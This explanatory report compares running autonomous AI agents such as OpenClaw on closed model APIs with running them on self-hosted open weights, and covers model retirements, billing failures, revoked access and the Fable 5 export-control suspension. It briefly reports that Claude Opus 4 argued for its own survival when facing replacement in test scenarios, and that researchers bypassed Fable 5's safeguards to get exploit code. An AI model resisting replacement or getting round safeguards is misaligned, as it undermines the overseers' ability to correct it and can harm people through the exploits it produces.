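# Closed Model APIs and Self-Hosted Open Weights as the Basis of an Autonomous Agent

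## What an autonomous agent runs on

An autonomous agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can use tools and carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. At every step, some machine has to run the model to turn input text into output text. The software can send the input to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI through a closed API, a network service that lets customers use a model whose weights the company keeps. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The operator can instead self-host a model by downloading open weights, which a developer has published and cannot take back from anyone who has a copy, and running them on bought or rented machines that the operator or the agent controls.

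An agent that runs on a closed API can lose access to its model if the company stops serving the customer. A self-hosted model can't be withdrawn this way, but if its server goes down, the operator, or perhaps the agent, has to restart it. The difference matters equally to people who want an agent to run without interruption and to people who want to be sure they can stop one.

### The four parts of an agent

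*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and act towards goals over multiple iterations. Such a system has four parts. The first is the model. The second is the inference service, the computers and programs that take in a request, run the trained model to produce output (inference) and return the result. The third is the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its files. The fourth is the files, which hold the agent's instructions and memory.

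OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source harness that came out in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The user chooses a model, and OpenClaw connects it to messaging apps, stored memory, tools and a scheduler. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) divides the platform into a gateway, an agent runtime, a tool layer, a mechanism for "skills" (add-on instructions for particular jobs) and persistent sessions with stored state. All five belong to the harness or the files. The model is a setting that the user can change without changing the rest.

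The files are plain text. In the layout described in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, operating instructions go in AGENTS.md, the persona and its boundaries in SOUL.md, a name in IDENTITY.md, the user's preferences in USER.md, and long-term memory in MEMORY.md. There is also a dated log for each day. By default, the harness copies the standing files into the prompt on every turn. It cuts any text beyond 20,000 characters per file or 60,000 across all files, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

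The model can edit this material. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined a June 2026 version of OpenClaw, found that the model writes and re-reads its memory with ordinary file tools, while the harness controls which files enter the prompt and how much space they get. One of the tools lets the model switch its session to a different model. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Language models retain nothing between sessions, so anything the agent needs to remember must be in a file. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by the Northeastern University group that ran several of these agents, describes daily journals and state-tracking files that the agents kept for this reason.

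An agent's parts differ enormously in size. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on agents that copy themselves, puts the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at about 50 kilobytes. The harness is larger, with OpenClaw's code repository listed at 148 megabytes in January 2026 by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, 20 million times the size of the identity files. Over a 10-megabit-per-second home connection, the identity files would take a fraction of a second to send and the weights about nine days.

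Anyone can therefore keep the agent's own files on a laptop, but the model usually runs somewhere else, and the project's advice has encouraged this. The developer wrote in OpenClaw's early README that any model would work but strongly recommended a paid Anthropic subscription. As late as May 2026, OpenClaw's *Local models* told users who wanted to run an agent comfortably on their own hardware to buy at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equally powerful GPU rig, for $30,000 or more. The guide's smallest recipe now calls for 8 gibibytes of memory, though OpenClaw warns that a model that answers a short prompt may still fail a full agent turn.

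### One reasoning step through a closed API

Before the agent's first model call, its owner needs an account with the provider and usually an API key, a secret string that ties each request to that account. Anthropic's *API overview* lists both as prerequisites. OpenClaw stores model logins and session transcripts in a separate directory from the identity files. Someone who copies only the identity files to a new machine therefore has the agent's instructions and memories but no way to run a model on them.

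A step begins when a message arrives or a timer fires. The harness then assembles the prompt from the files, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. OpenClaw's timer, the heartbeat, starts a turn every 30 minutes by default. Agents called "autonomous" vary widely in how much they do without human prompting. Shapira and colleagues found that humans set off most of their agents' actions, and that heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to fire.

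The harness sends the prompt to the provider as a web request. In the examples in Anthropic's *Working with messages*, the API key goes in a header, and the body contains the model name, a limit on the reply's length and the messages. By default, the API does not carry a conversation over from one call to the next, so the harness has to send the whole history every time.

The provider checks the key and the account, runs inference on its own hardware, and returns the model's text with the reason it stopped and a token count. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers use to measure and charge for use. In Anthropic's example, the message "Hello, Claude" is 12 input tokens and the reply "Hello!" is 6 output tokens. An OpenClaw turn can begin with 60,000 characters of files, or roughly 15,000 tokens at four characters each, before any message is added.

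API customers usually pay in advance. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my API usage* describes prepaid credits, and a customer who runs out can no longer call the API. OpenAI also puts new API accounts on prepaid billing, with a minimum purchase of $5 and automatic top-up on by default at setup.

If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history again. A long task may need dozens of these round trips, and each one requires a valid key, a funded account and a provider whose service is up. When one of these is missing, the harness gets a numbered error instead of a reply. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a problem with the key and 402 for a problem with billing. A 429 error usually means the customer has hit a rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens in a given time.

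### The same step on a self-hosted server

Self-hosting changes little for the harness. The operator first starts an inference engine, the program that loads weights onto GPUs and answers requests. vLLM is a common one, and it accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API. In the setup described in OpenClaw's *vLLM*, the user starts the engine with the name of a model and points OpenClaw at a port on the same computer. The harness builds the prompt from the same files as it would for a closed API and sends it in much the same form. The reply comes from the same computer or another one on the operator's network.

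An agent that runs on self-hosted weights needs no provider account. The harness still expects a key, but any non-empty string works if the server does not check it. OpenClaw's sample configuration sets the price of input and output tokens to zero because nobody meters them. The operator instead pays for hardware and electricity, or rents a server. Self-hosting also removes the provider's safety filters, so OpenClaw advises users of local models to keep their agents' permissions narrow.

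A self-hosted model also fails differently. If the engine has stopped or is still loading the weights, the harness reports "connection refused", and NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* advises checking that the server is up. If a reply breaks off halfway and memory was short, OpenClaw suggests looking in the system's crash log to see whether the machine killed the model server. Because no outside provider is involved, the operator has to find and fix the fault in the engine, drivers or hardware.

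| Part | Rough size | With a closed API | With self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte at 500 billion parameters | The provider keeps them | The operator holds a copy |
| Inference service | One or more GPU machines | The provider runs it | The operator or the agent runs it |
| Harness | About 150 megabytes | The operator runs it | The operator runs it |
| Instruction and memory files | About 50 kilobytes | The operator holds them | The operator holds them |
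| Access key | A short string | The provider issues it and can cancel it | The operator sets one or does without |

An agent's substrate is the model and the computing service or machines that run it, which are the first two rows. The harness also needs a machine. Shapira and colleagues rented a virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage for each agent from the hosting company Fly.io, which could in principle have closed their account. That risk exists whichever model the agent uses, so it does not distinguish the two arrangements. Their study also shows that the same harness can run with different models. Six of their named agents used OpenClaw, two with Claude Opus, a closed model, and four with Kimi K2.5, which has open weights. Using open weights does not necessarily mean self-hosting, because a third party can serve an open-weight model over its own API.

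### Revocation and upkeep failure

Revocation is a decision by a provider or an authority to end access for a particular customer or group. Withdrawing an old model from all customers on an announced date is retirement. An owner who switches off their own agent is not revoking access in this sense. Nor is an owner who cancels a leaked key and issues a new one, since the customer still has access.

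Upkeep failure is the loss of the substrate because something it needs to run has lapsed or broken, without anyone deciding that the agent should lose it. Examples include a full disk on a self-hosted server and an outage at a provider, though in an outage the upkeep is the provider's job and the customer can only wait.

Error codes do not match this distinction exactly. Anthropic returns the same 401 for a revoked key and an expired one. OpenAI's *Error codes* lists 429 for too many requests in a short time, an empty balance, a spending limit that the customer set, and a usage limit that OpenAI assigned.

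An agent that runs on a closed API can lose access to its model because its owner's payment card expired. If the card expires without the owner noticing, the next automatic top-up fails. *Prepaid credits*, the billing guide of the smaller API vendor Gloo, explains that the vendor emails the owner that the card was declined, existing credit keeps working until it runs out, and every request after that returns a 402 error. OpenAI instead returns a 429 error labeled "credit_balance_exhausted" and warns that retrying will not restore access. The key remains valid throughout, and the model remains available to other customers.

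This is an upkeep failure by the definitions above, though it resembles revocation because the company is refusing a longstanding paying customer whose request it could choose to allow. The refusal followed from a missed payment. The company requires accounts to have credit, a condition any customer can meet, and nobody applied it to this owner in particular. The owner can restore the agent's access by entering a new card number and buying credit. A customer whom the provider has banned cannot regain access that way.

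If a court orders the bank to block the card to stop the agent, that is revocation, because an authority has made a decision about a particular customer and is using the payment system to carry it out. The API may still return exactly the same error. Blocking a whole country is also revocation, even though it works through a general rule, because someone chose the group to exclude and its members cannot regain access by paying. OpenAI has a separate error, 403, for requests from countries it does not support. Access can also lapse without a card problem, since credits bought from OpenAI expire after a year and the balance in a forgotten account can lapse.

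The card case also shows that a closed API needs a little upkeep. The main difference is that others can withdraw a closed API even from an owner who pays on time, whereas a self-hosted model stops sooner or later unless someone maintains it. Renting the GPU server blurs this difference a little, because the hosting company can close the account and an expired card will stop a rented server just as it stops an API. But an operator who loses a rented server can load the same weights onto another one if a copy exists elsewhere, while a customer who loses a closed API has no weights to load.

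## Planned retirement of models behind a closed API

A company that keeps a model's weights also decides how long to run them. Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every couple of months and switch off old ones on dates they publish in advance. Customers keep their account, key and credit, but requests for a model fail from its shutdown date on. An agent that depends on a closed API for several years will probably have its model retired more than once.

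Anthropic retires models mainly because of cost. According to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the expense and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to how many it serves. OpenAI told customers in an April 2026 email, reproduced in the thread *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum, that dropping older models would improve reliability and simplify the choice of model.

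### The life cycle and the notice

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sorts models into four states. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates and may be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic advises against using it, recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. A retired model is no longer available. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 but had still not set a retirement date in early December. In spring 2026, Anthropic still closed deprecated models to new customers, but it no longer does.

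OpenAI classifies its models as active, deprecated or shutdown. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* used "legacy" for models that no longer received updates, as a signal that developers should probably switch to another model.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, such as its Codex coding models. It may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Both companies post the notice on a web page and email customers who are using the model.

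Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after launch. It calls these dates tentative, but the models it has retired since all lasted at least until theirs. The spring 2026 list gave August 5, 2026 as the earliest date for Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic retired the model that day. Claude Opus 4 lasted a month past its earliest date and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months. An owner can therefore roughly estimate a Claude model's lifespan on the day it is released.

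On the retirement date, requests to Anthropic's API for the old model fail with a 404 error of type "not_found_error", and retrying doesn't help. OpenAI's error may be harder to interpret. A July 2026 thread in the deprecations category of OpenAI's forum is titled with the message that a model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". This message doesn't distinguish a retired model from one the account lacks permission to use.

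### Snapshots, aliases and fine-tuned versions

Providers often give one model two names. A dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to a fixed version, called a snapshot. An alias, such as gpt-5, refers to a snapshot too, but the provider can later switch it to a different one. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini to a newer snapshot in January 2026. Customers who wanted the older version had to request it by its dated name.

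An alias rarely protects an agent from retirement. OpenAI is withdrawing the name gpt-5 on the same day as the snapshot behind it, and Anthropic does the same with the undated name for Claude Opus 4.5. One OpenAI alias, chat-latest, is an exception because it points to the model ChatGPT currently uses. An agent that used it would not have to change the name in its settings, but OpenAI could replace the model at any time, and it recommends other models for production use. Such aliases can also be shut down, as chatgpt-4o-latest was in February 2026.

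The lists can be unclear. The notice for GPT-4o covers only dated snapshots, but most website plugins call the model by its bare name, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. The article advised readers to assume that both the snapshots and the bare name would stop working. Developers in the *Deprecation notice* thread found the alias gpt-4-turbo on the April list without the snapshot it pointed to. OpenAI's email also listed an embedding model by mistake, and someone later added a correction to the post.

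Some customers fine-tune a model by paying the provider to train it further on their own examples. The provider also keeps the resulting weights. Under OpenAI's current rule, a fine-tuned version shuts down on the same date as its base model. OpenAI gives no reason for the rule, but a fine-tuned version is a modified copy of the base model, so serving it means keeping an old model running, which is the expense that retirement is meant to avoid.

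OpenAI can choose to keep fine-tuned models running after it shuts down their base model. When it deprecated a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it exempted the fine-tuned versions. The base model shut down in September 2024, and by one developer's tally in the thread, the fine-tuned versions had until October 2026. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with every fine-tuned version of them. After January 6, the owner of an agent that depends on one of these versions can't train a replacement at OpenAI.

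### Service lives so far

The table below lists release and shutdown dates for ten models, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages. OpenAI's release dates come from its changelog and deprecation history. Anthropic's deprecation page has no release dates, so the table uses the date in each Claude model's name, which can be a few days earlier than the public launch. Shutdown dates after early December 2026 are scheduled.

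| Model | Release | Notice | Shutdown | Days of notice | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | Jun 13, 2023 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | 40 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 189 | 22 months |
| GPT-4.5 preview | Feb 27, 2025 | Apr 14, 2025 | Jul 14, 2025 | 91 | 4.5 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | 21 months |
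| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 62 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 61 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Jan 14, 2026 | Apr 22, 2026 | Jul 23, 2026 | 92 | 6 months |

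Models are being retired sooner after release. GPT-4 lasted more than three years, while none of the listed models released since the start of 2025 will reach two. The three newest Claude models in the table lasted 12 to 14 months. Anthropic also gives less notice than it used to. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days, about the minimum it promises, in each of its last six announcements.

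The variants and previews were available for the shortest time. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI built for the long coding tasks that people give to agents, was available for just over six months. An owner who picks the model best suited to agent work may therefore have to replace it sooner than a general-purpose model.

Developers often complain that OpenAI gives too little notice before retiring models, though most of the notices they complain about met the company's stated policy. One developer called the April 2026 retirement list "super fast", but OpenAI gave six months' notice for the general models on it and three for the Codex models. In June 2025, developers were angry about an email on the coming retirement of GPT-4.5. OpenAI had announced the date in April, and VentureBeat reported that the email was a scheduled reminder. The current policy allows OpenAI to retire preview models with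 far less notice.

Other complaints were about removals from ChatGPT, which did not affect agents that call the API. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it remained available through the API. In January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from the app, and again left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

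On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on January 14, 2027. This gave users 92 days' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises at least six months for these models. On October 30, a developer started a forum thread to object that the shutdown came "without required notice". Digital Matters also found the notice shorter than the policy allows and observed that OpenAI had given no reason. The policy permits a faster timeline for safety or compliance, but OpenAI did not invoke that exception in the announcement, so the complaint is justified. An agent owner who relies on an OpenAI model should probably plan for three months' notice.

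### Three years unattended

Suppose an owner starts an agent on a Claude Opus model the day it launches and leaves the agent alone for 36 months. Anthropic retires each Opus model 13 months after launch, as it did with Opus 4. Judging by the earliest retirement dates on its lists, Anthropic launched six Opus models between November 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months, so the newest Opus is about a month old on average.

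An agent that switched to each new Opus model on release would change models about 18 times in three years and would never be using a model when it was retired. Most owners would want fewer changes, since each one can alter how the agent behaves.

An agent that stays on its model until the shutdown date and then takes the newest Opus first has to switch models in month 13. Its second model is already a month old by then and has 12 months left, so the second forced switch comes in month 25. The third would fall in month 37, just after the period ends, so the agent faces two forced switches in total.

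If the agent instead picks the replacement when the notice arrives but does not switch until the last day, it gets less use out of each model. With 60 days' notice, a replacement that was a month old at the announcement is three months old at the switch and has 10 months left. The three forced moves then come in months 13, 23 and 33.

If every model lasts L months and is a months old when the agent adopts it, the first forced move comes in month L and later ones come every L − a months. With GPT-5's 16-month life and OpenAI's six-month notice, an agent that takes the newest model moves in months 16 and 31. An agent that chooses its replacement when notice is given and switches on the last day moves in months 16, 25 and 34. The totals are again two and three moves.

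The recommended replacement can change between the retirement notice and the shutdown. In August 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by November it had changed this to GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent that acted in December on a saved August recommendation would adopt a five-month-old model, whereas checking the recommendation again before switching would give it one about ten weeks old.

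Some customers fared worse than in this example. OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest to users of chatgpt-4o-latest, which shut down on February 17, 2026. Anyone who switched that day was notified of the replacement's retirement 64 days later and lost access to it on July 23, after 156 days. Customers on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, by contrast, could have run an agent on it for more than three years without a forced move. The example assumes that both companies will keep retiring models at the pace of 2025 and 2026, which neither has promised to do.

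### What the agent can do alone

An agent can do much of the work of moving to a new model. Both companies' deprecation pages are public, so an agent with web access can read them. OpenAI also recently added an optional field, shutdown_date, to the results of the API call that lists its models. In April 2026 a developer, PranavRamalingam, objected in *Model status uncertainty in modelsList API* that the call did not show whether a model was active or deprecated. Another developer had asked in *Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API* for dates that would let software warn its owner. An agent can now check the field against the calendar in a scheduled job, though such jobs may fail to run, as they did in Shapira and colleagues' study.

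The next step is to change the model's name in the settings, which an OpenClaw agent can do for its own session. The name may appear in more than one place. Digital Matters tells website owners to search their databases as well as their code, because many plugins save the choice of model as a setting. An agent with scheduled tasks or several tools would need to do a similar search.

A new model may also reject requests that the old one accepted. Claude models from version 4.7 on return a 400 error if the request sets a custom temperature, a number that controls how random the output is. Anthropic recommends that Opus 4.5 users move to Opus 5.5. If a user who sets a custom temperature changed only the model name, every request would fail.

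OpenAI requires tool calls to GPT-6 Astra to go through its Responses API and tells developers to use the same interface for GPT-6.1 Sol. A harness that sends tool calls through the older Chat Completions interface therefore needs new code. An agent that can edit its own harness might write that code, but a mistake could leave it unable to call any model.

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the retiring model and its replacement and compare output, speed and cost before they switch. An agent can do this while both are available. A replacement with a lower price per token may still cost more to run. Digital Matters warns that GPT-6 Luna, the successor to GPT-4o, is cheaper per token but reasons before answering by default, which can raise the bill and slow replies.

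The agent has to finish all of this before the shutdown date. After that, the harness still runs and receives the error, but the model that would have read the error and chosen a replacement is no longer available. Unless someone has set up a fallback, a second model that the harness switches to when the first one fails, the unattended agent stops in month 13 and makes none of its forced moves.

### What may need the owner

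Retirement notices are emailed to the customer, so an agent without access to that inbox won't see them. Anthropic warns customers who use Claude through a cloud platform not to rely on these emails. They have to check which retirement dates apply to them, because some platforms set their own.

The owner may also have limited what the account can do. According to OpenAI's changelog, administrators can restrict a project to an approved list of models, set a monthly spending cap and give API keys an expiry date. If the replacement model is not on the approved list, the agent can't add it without administrator rights. If the replacement costs more, the agent may reach the cap and get 429 errors until someone raises it or a new month begins. These limits are sensible for an unattended program, but any of them can stop an agent that has handled its migration correctly.

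Some models require the provider's approval. Only organizations approved by OpenAI can use GPT-6 Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, and the more specialized cybersecurity models in its Daybreak program require a separate application. GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview shuts down in February 2027, and OpenAI's deprecation list directs its users to the most capable cyber model available to them, which depends on what OpenAI has approved for their organization. If a provider requires new contract terms or proof of identity before it grants access, a person has to accept the terms or supply the proof.

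The owner can sometimes pay to postpone the move. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity "in some cases", meaning it reserves machines for one customer and keeps a model running on them after its public shutdown. Customers have to ask its sales team for this.

### Why preserved weights do not restore access

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it deprecates a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and keep the answers with a report. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models.

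Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and sometimes behaved harmfully when it had no other option. An agent that checks the deprecation page for its own model can learn during routine work that it will be replaced. The tests do not show that an agent would react the same way to a routine notice, but they are a reason to let software or a person handle the retirement date.

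Keeping the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back, and it hopes to do so for some models if serving them becomes cheaper. It has set no date and has not said which models it would choose. To serve a retired model again, it would have to load the stored weights onto GPUs and accept the model's name in its API. The commitment doesn't include giving customers a copy of the weights to run themselves.

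OpenAI makes no such promise in its deprecation policy. A developer asked on its forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. The answer would make no practical difference to an agent that needs its model next week.

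## Unplanned loss of API access

A retirement date gives an agent's owner time to plan, but a provider, a government or a data center fault can cut off access with little warning. An API customer can lose access without a retirement date in six ways.

1. **Rate limit or spending cap.** The provider refuses requests above a set amount and accepts them again later.
2. **Revoked key.** The provider cancels one key, and the customer's account stays open.
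3. **Suspended account.** The provider blocks the customer, so every key on the account fails and the customer cannot create another.
4. **Excluded country or class of customer.** A provider or a government bars a whole group regardless of what any member has done, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
5. **Ended contract.** One side terminates a negotiated supply agreement, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026 with the coding tool Cursor.
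6. **Outage.** The service fails for customers who are still entitled to use it.

An outage is an upkeep failure, while a suspension, an exclusion or a provider's decision to end a contract is a revocation. A rate limit is neither, since it reduces the customer's access without ending it.

| Loss | Who decides | Notice | What the harness receives | What can restore access without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
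| Rate limit or spending cap | The provider sets rate limits, and the owner can set a cap | The owner can usually look it up | 429 | Waiting |
| Revoked key | The provider | Possibly none | 401 | Nothing |
| Suspended account | The provider | Possibly none | Usually 401 or 403 | Nothing |
| Excluded country or class | A government or the provider | Hours at most for Fable 5 | 403 from OpenAI for an unsupported country, 404 for Fable 5 | A switch to a model that the exclusion does not cover |
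| Ended contract | Either party | 76 days for Cursor | Depends on the product that held the contract | A switch to another supplier's model |
| Outage | Nobody | None | An error in the 500s, or no reply | Waiting |

The last column is short because the agent gets no chance to prepare, whereas it can prepare before a model is retired. The harness can only take steps already programmed into it, such as retrying or switching to a fallback.

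### Limits and subscriptions

Agents reach rate limits sooner than people do because the harness sends the whole history at every step. If a provider counts every input token toward a limit of 100,000 a minute, an OpenClaw agent whose turns begin with 15,000 tokens of files can make six calls a minute. Once the history has grown to 50,000 tokens, it can make only two. After a 429 error, the harness waits and tries again, so the task takes longer but nobody has to step in.

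Waiting works less well for a monthly spending cap than for a rate limit, because the cap can leave an agent without a model for weeks. Waiting does not help at all when a prepaid balance is empty. OpenAI reports all three as a 429 error, so a harness that always retries after a 429 may keep sending requests that cannot succeed.

Some owners run their agents on a monthly subscription instead of an API account, as OpenClaw's developer once recommended. Most paid Claude plans have a usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. A subscriber who reaches a limit can buy usage credits and continue at pay-as-you-go prices. An agent that runs all night is much more likely to need these credits than a person who chats for an hour.

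In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their subscription allowances through OpenClaw. It told customers in an email, copied in the forum thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, that the change would take effect at noon Pacific time on April 4 and would later cover all third-party harnesses. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with Claude if they turned on "extra usage", which Anthropic billed separately. The Next Web (2026) reported that users' monthly costs could rise to 50 times what they had been paying, and that OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. An agent whose owner missed the email would probably have stopped that Saturday, even though the subscription was paid and still worked in Anthropic's own apps.

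Anthropic's policy then became harder to follow. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* described a plan to give programmatic use, including third-party apps, its own monthly credit of $20 to $200, billed at API rates. Anthropic paused that plan on June 15 and wrote in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that third-party app usage would "still draw from your subscription limits". The notice doesn't mention OpenClaw or the April rule, so OpenClaw users could not tell from it whether that rule still applied.

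Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently bars third-party developers from routing requests through subscription credentials on behalf of their users. Developers who build products on Claude should use API keys or a supported cloud provider. Anthropic may enforce these restrictions without prior notice. An owner with an API key can still run a third-party harness and pay by the token. Since October 7, Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions have included monthly API credits, which customers use with an API key.

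A subscription's usage allowance can also shrink when the provider corrects an accounting error. In late November 2026, OpenAI found that it had been undercounting subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Malik's *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*. After the fix, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before. An agent that had been spreading its weekly allowance evenly over seven days of Astra use would now run out after five. OpenAI did not charge for the uncounted use, and it gave subscribers one extra reset of their allowance. The error had lasted barely a week, so few owners can have built much around the larger allowance.

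### Cancelled keys and suspended accounts

Cancelling a key stops only the programs that use it. If the provider has no complaint against the account, the owner can create a new key in a few minutes and the agent resumes with its files intact. An owner could let the agent issue its own keys, but it could then undo the main benefit of a separate key, which is that someone can cancel it.

Security researchers have studied this dependence in malware that calls a commercial language model while it runs, for instance to generate code, and carries the API key and prompts inside the program file. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, for text that matched the format of providers' keys. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that the search found more than 7,000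 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, but some were malware. The researchers also searched for embedded prompts and found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware of this kind.

If the provider revokes the embedded key, the program loses the abilities that depend on it. This follows from how such programs work, so it should hold for any program that depends on one embedded key. But someone has to find and report the key, and the provider has to act. The SentinelLABS search found nearly as many keys as files, so revoking one key would usually disable one program or a handful. Any part of the program that doesn't need the model would keep working.

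An account suspension is harder to recover from, because the owner has to appeal or find another provider. An agent can also cause the suspension, since the provider ties the agent's requests to the owner's account and may see only that the account has broken the rules.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US export control directive covering both models. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the Department of Commerce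 issued the order.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Estimating which country a request came from wouldn't have been enough, because the order barred a French engineer working in Ohio but not an American working in Paris. Checking the API key wouldn't have been enough either, because a key identifies an account, which may belong to a company with employees of many nationalities.

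US customers therefore lost the model although the government had not decided to cut them off. For them it was like a model retirement with no date announced in advance. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an agent could continue on the same account and key if the harness changed the model name.

The developer Simon Willison logged his last successful call to Fable 5 before his requests began to return a 404, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. Anthropic uses the same code for a retired model, and the error did not indicate that the loss was temporary. A harness that responded by permanently changing its model setting would have stayed on the replacement after Fable 5 came back, until someone changed the setting again.

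Buying access through an intermediary didn't prevent the loss either. Vercel, a web hosting company that offers models from many developers through its AI Gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. According to devtake, Vercel said it didn't know "if or when" access would return.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because, in its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so customers had little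 other information for judging how long the suspension would last.

On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations resume using Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1 and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Fable 5 had been available for three days before an outage of more than 18 days. An OpenClaw agent still configured to use it, with the default half-hourly heartbeat, would have failed to complete about 900 scheduled turns.

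When Fable 5 returned, it also had a new safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and replies. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. A coding agent might therefore run some steps on a model other than the one in its settings.

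*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A provider with such checks could apply a similar directive only to the people the order covers. An agent's access might then depend on whether its owner had already proved their nationality, which the agent could not do for them.

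### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Users of the coding tool Cursor could access OpenAI's models under Cursor's own contract with OpenAI. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, as reported in Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed shutting off access on November 12.

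According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the maximum notice the contract provided, 76 days, which is less than half of the six months it promises before retiring a generally available model. It also decided not to supply Cursor with any future models during the notice period.

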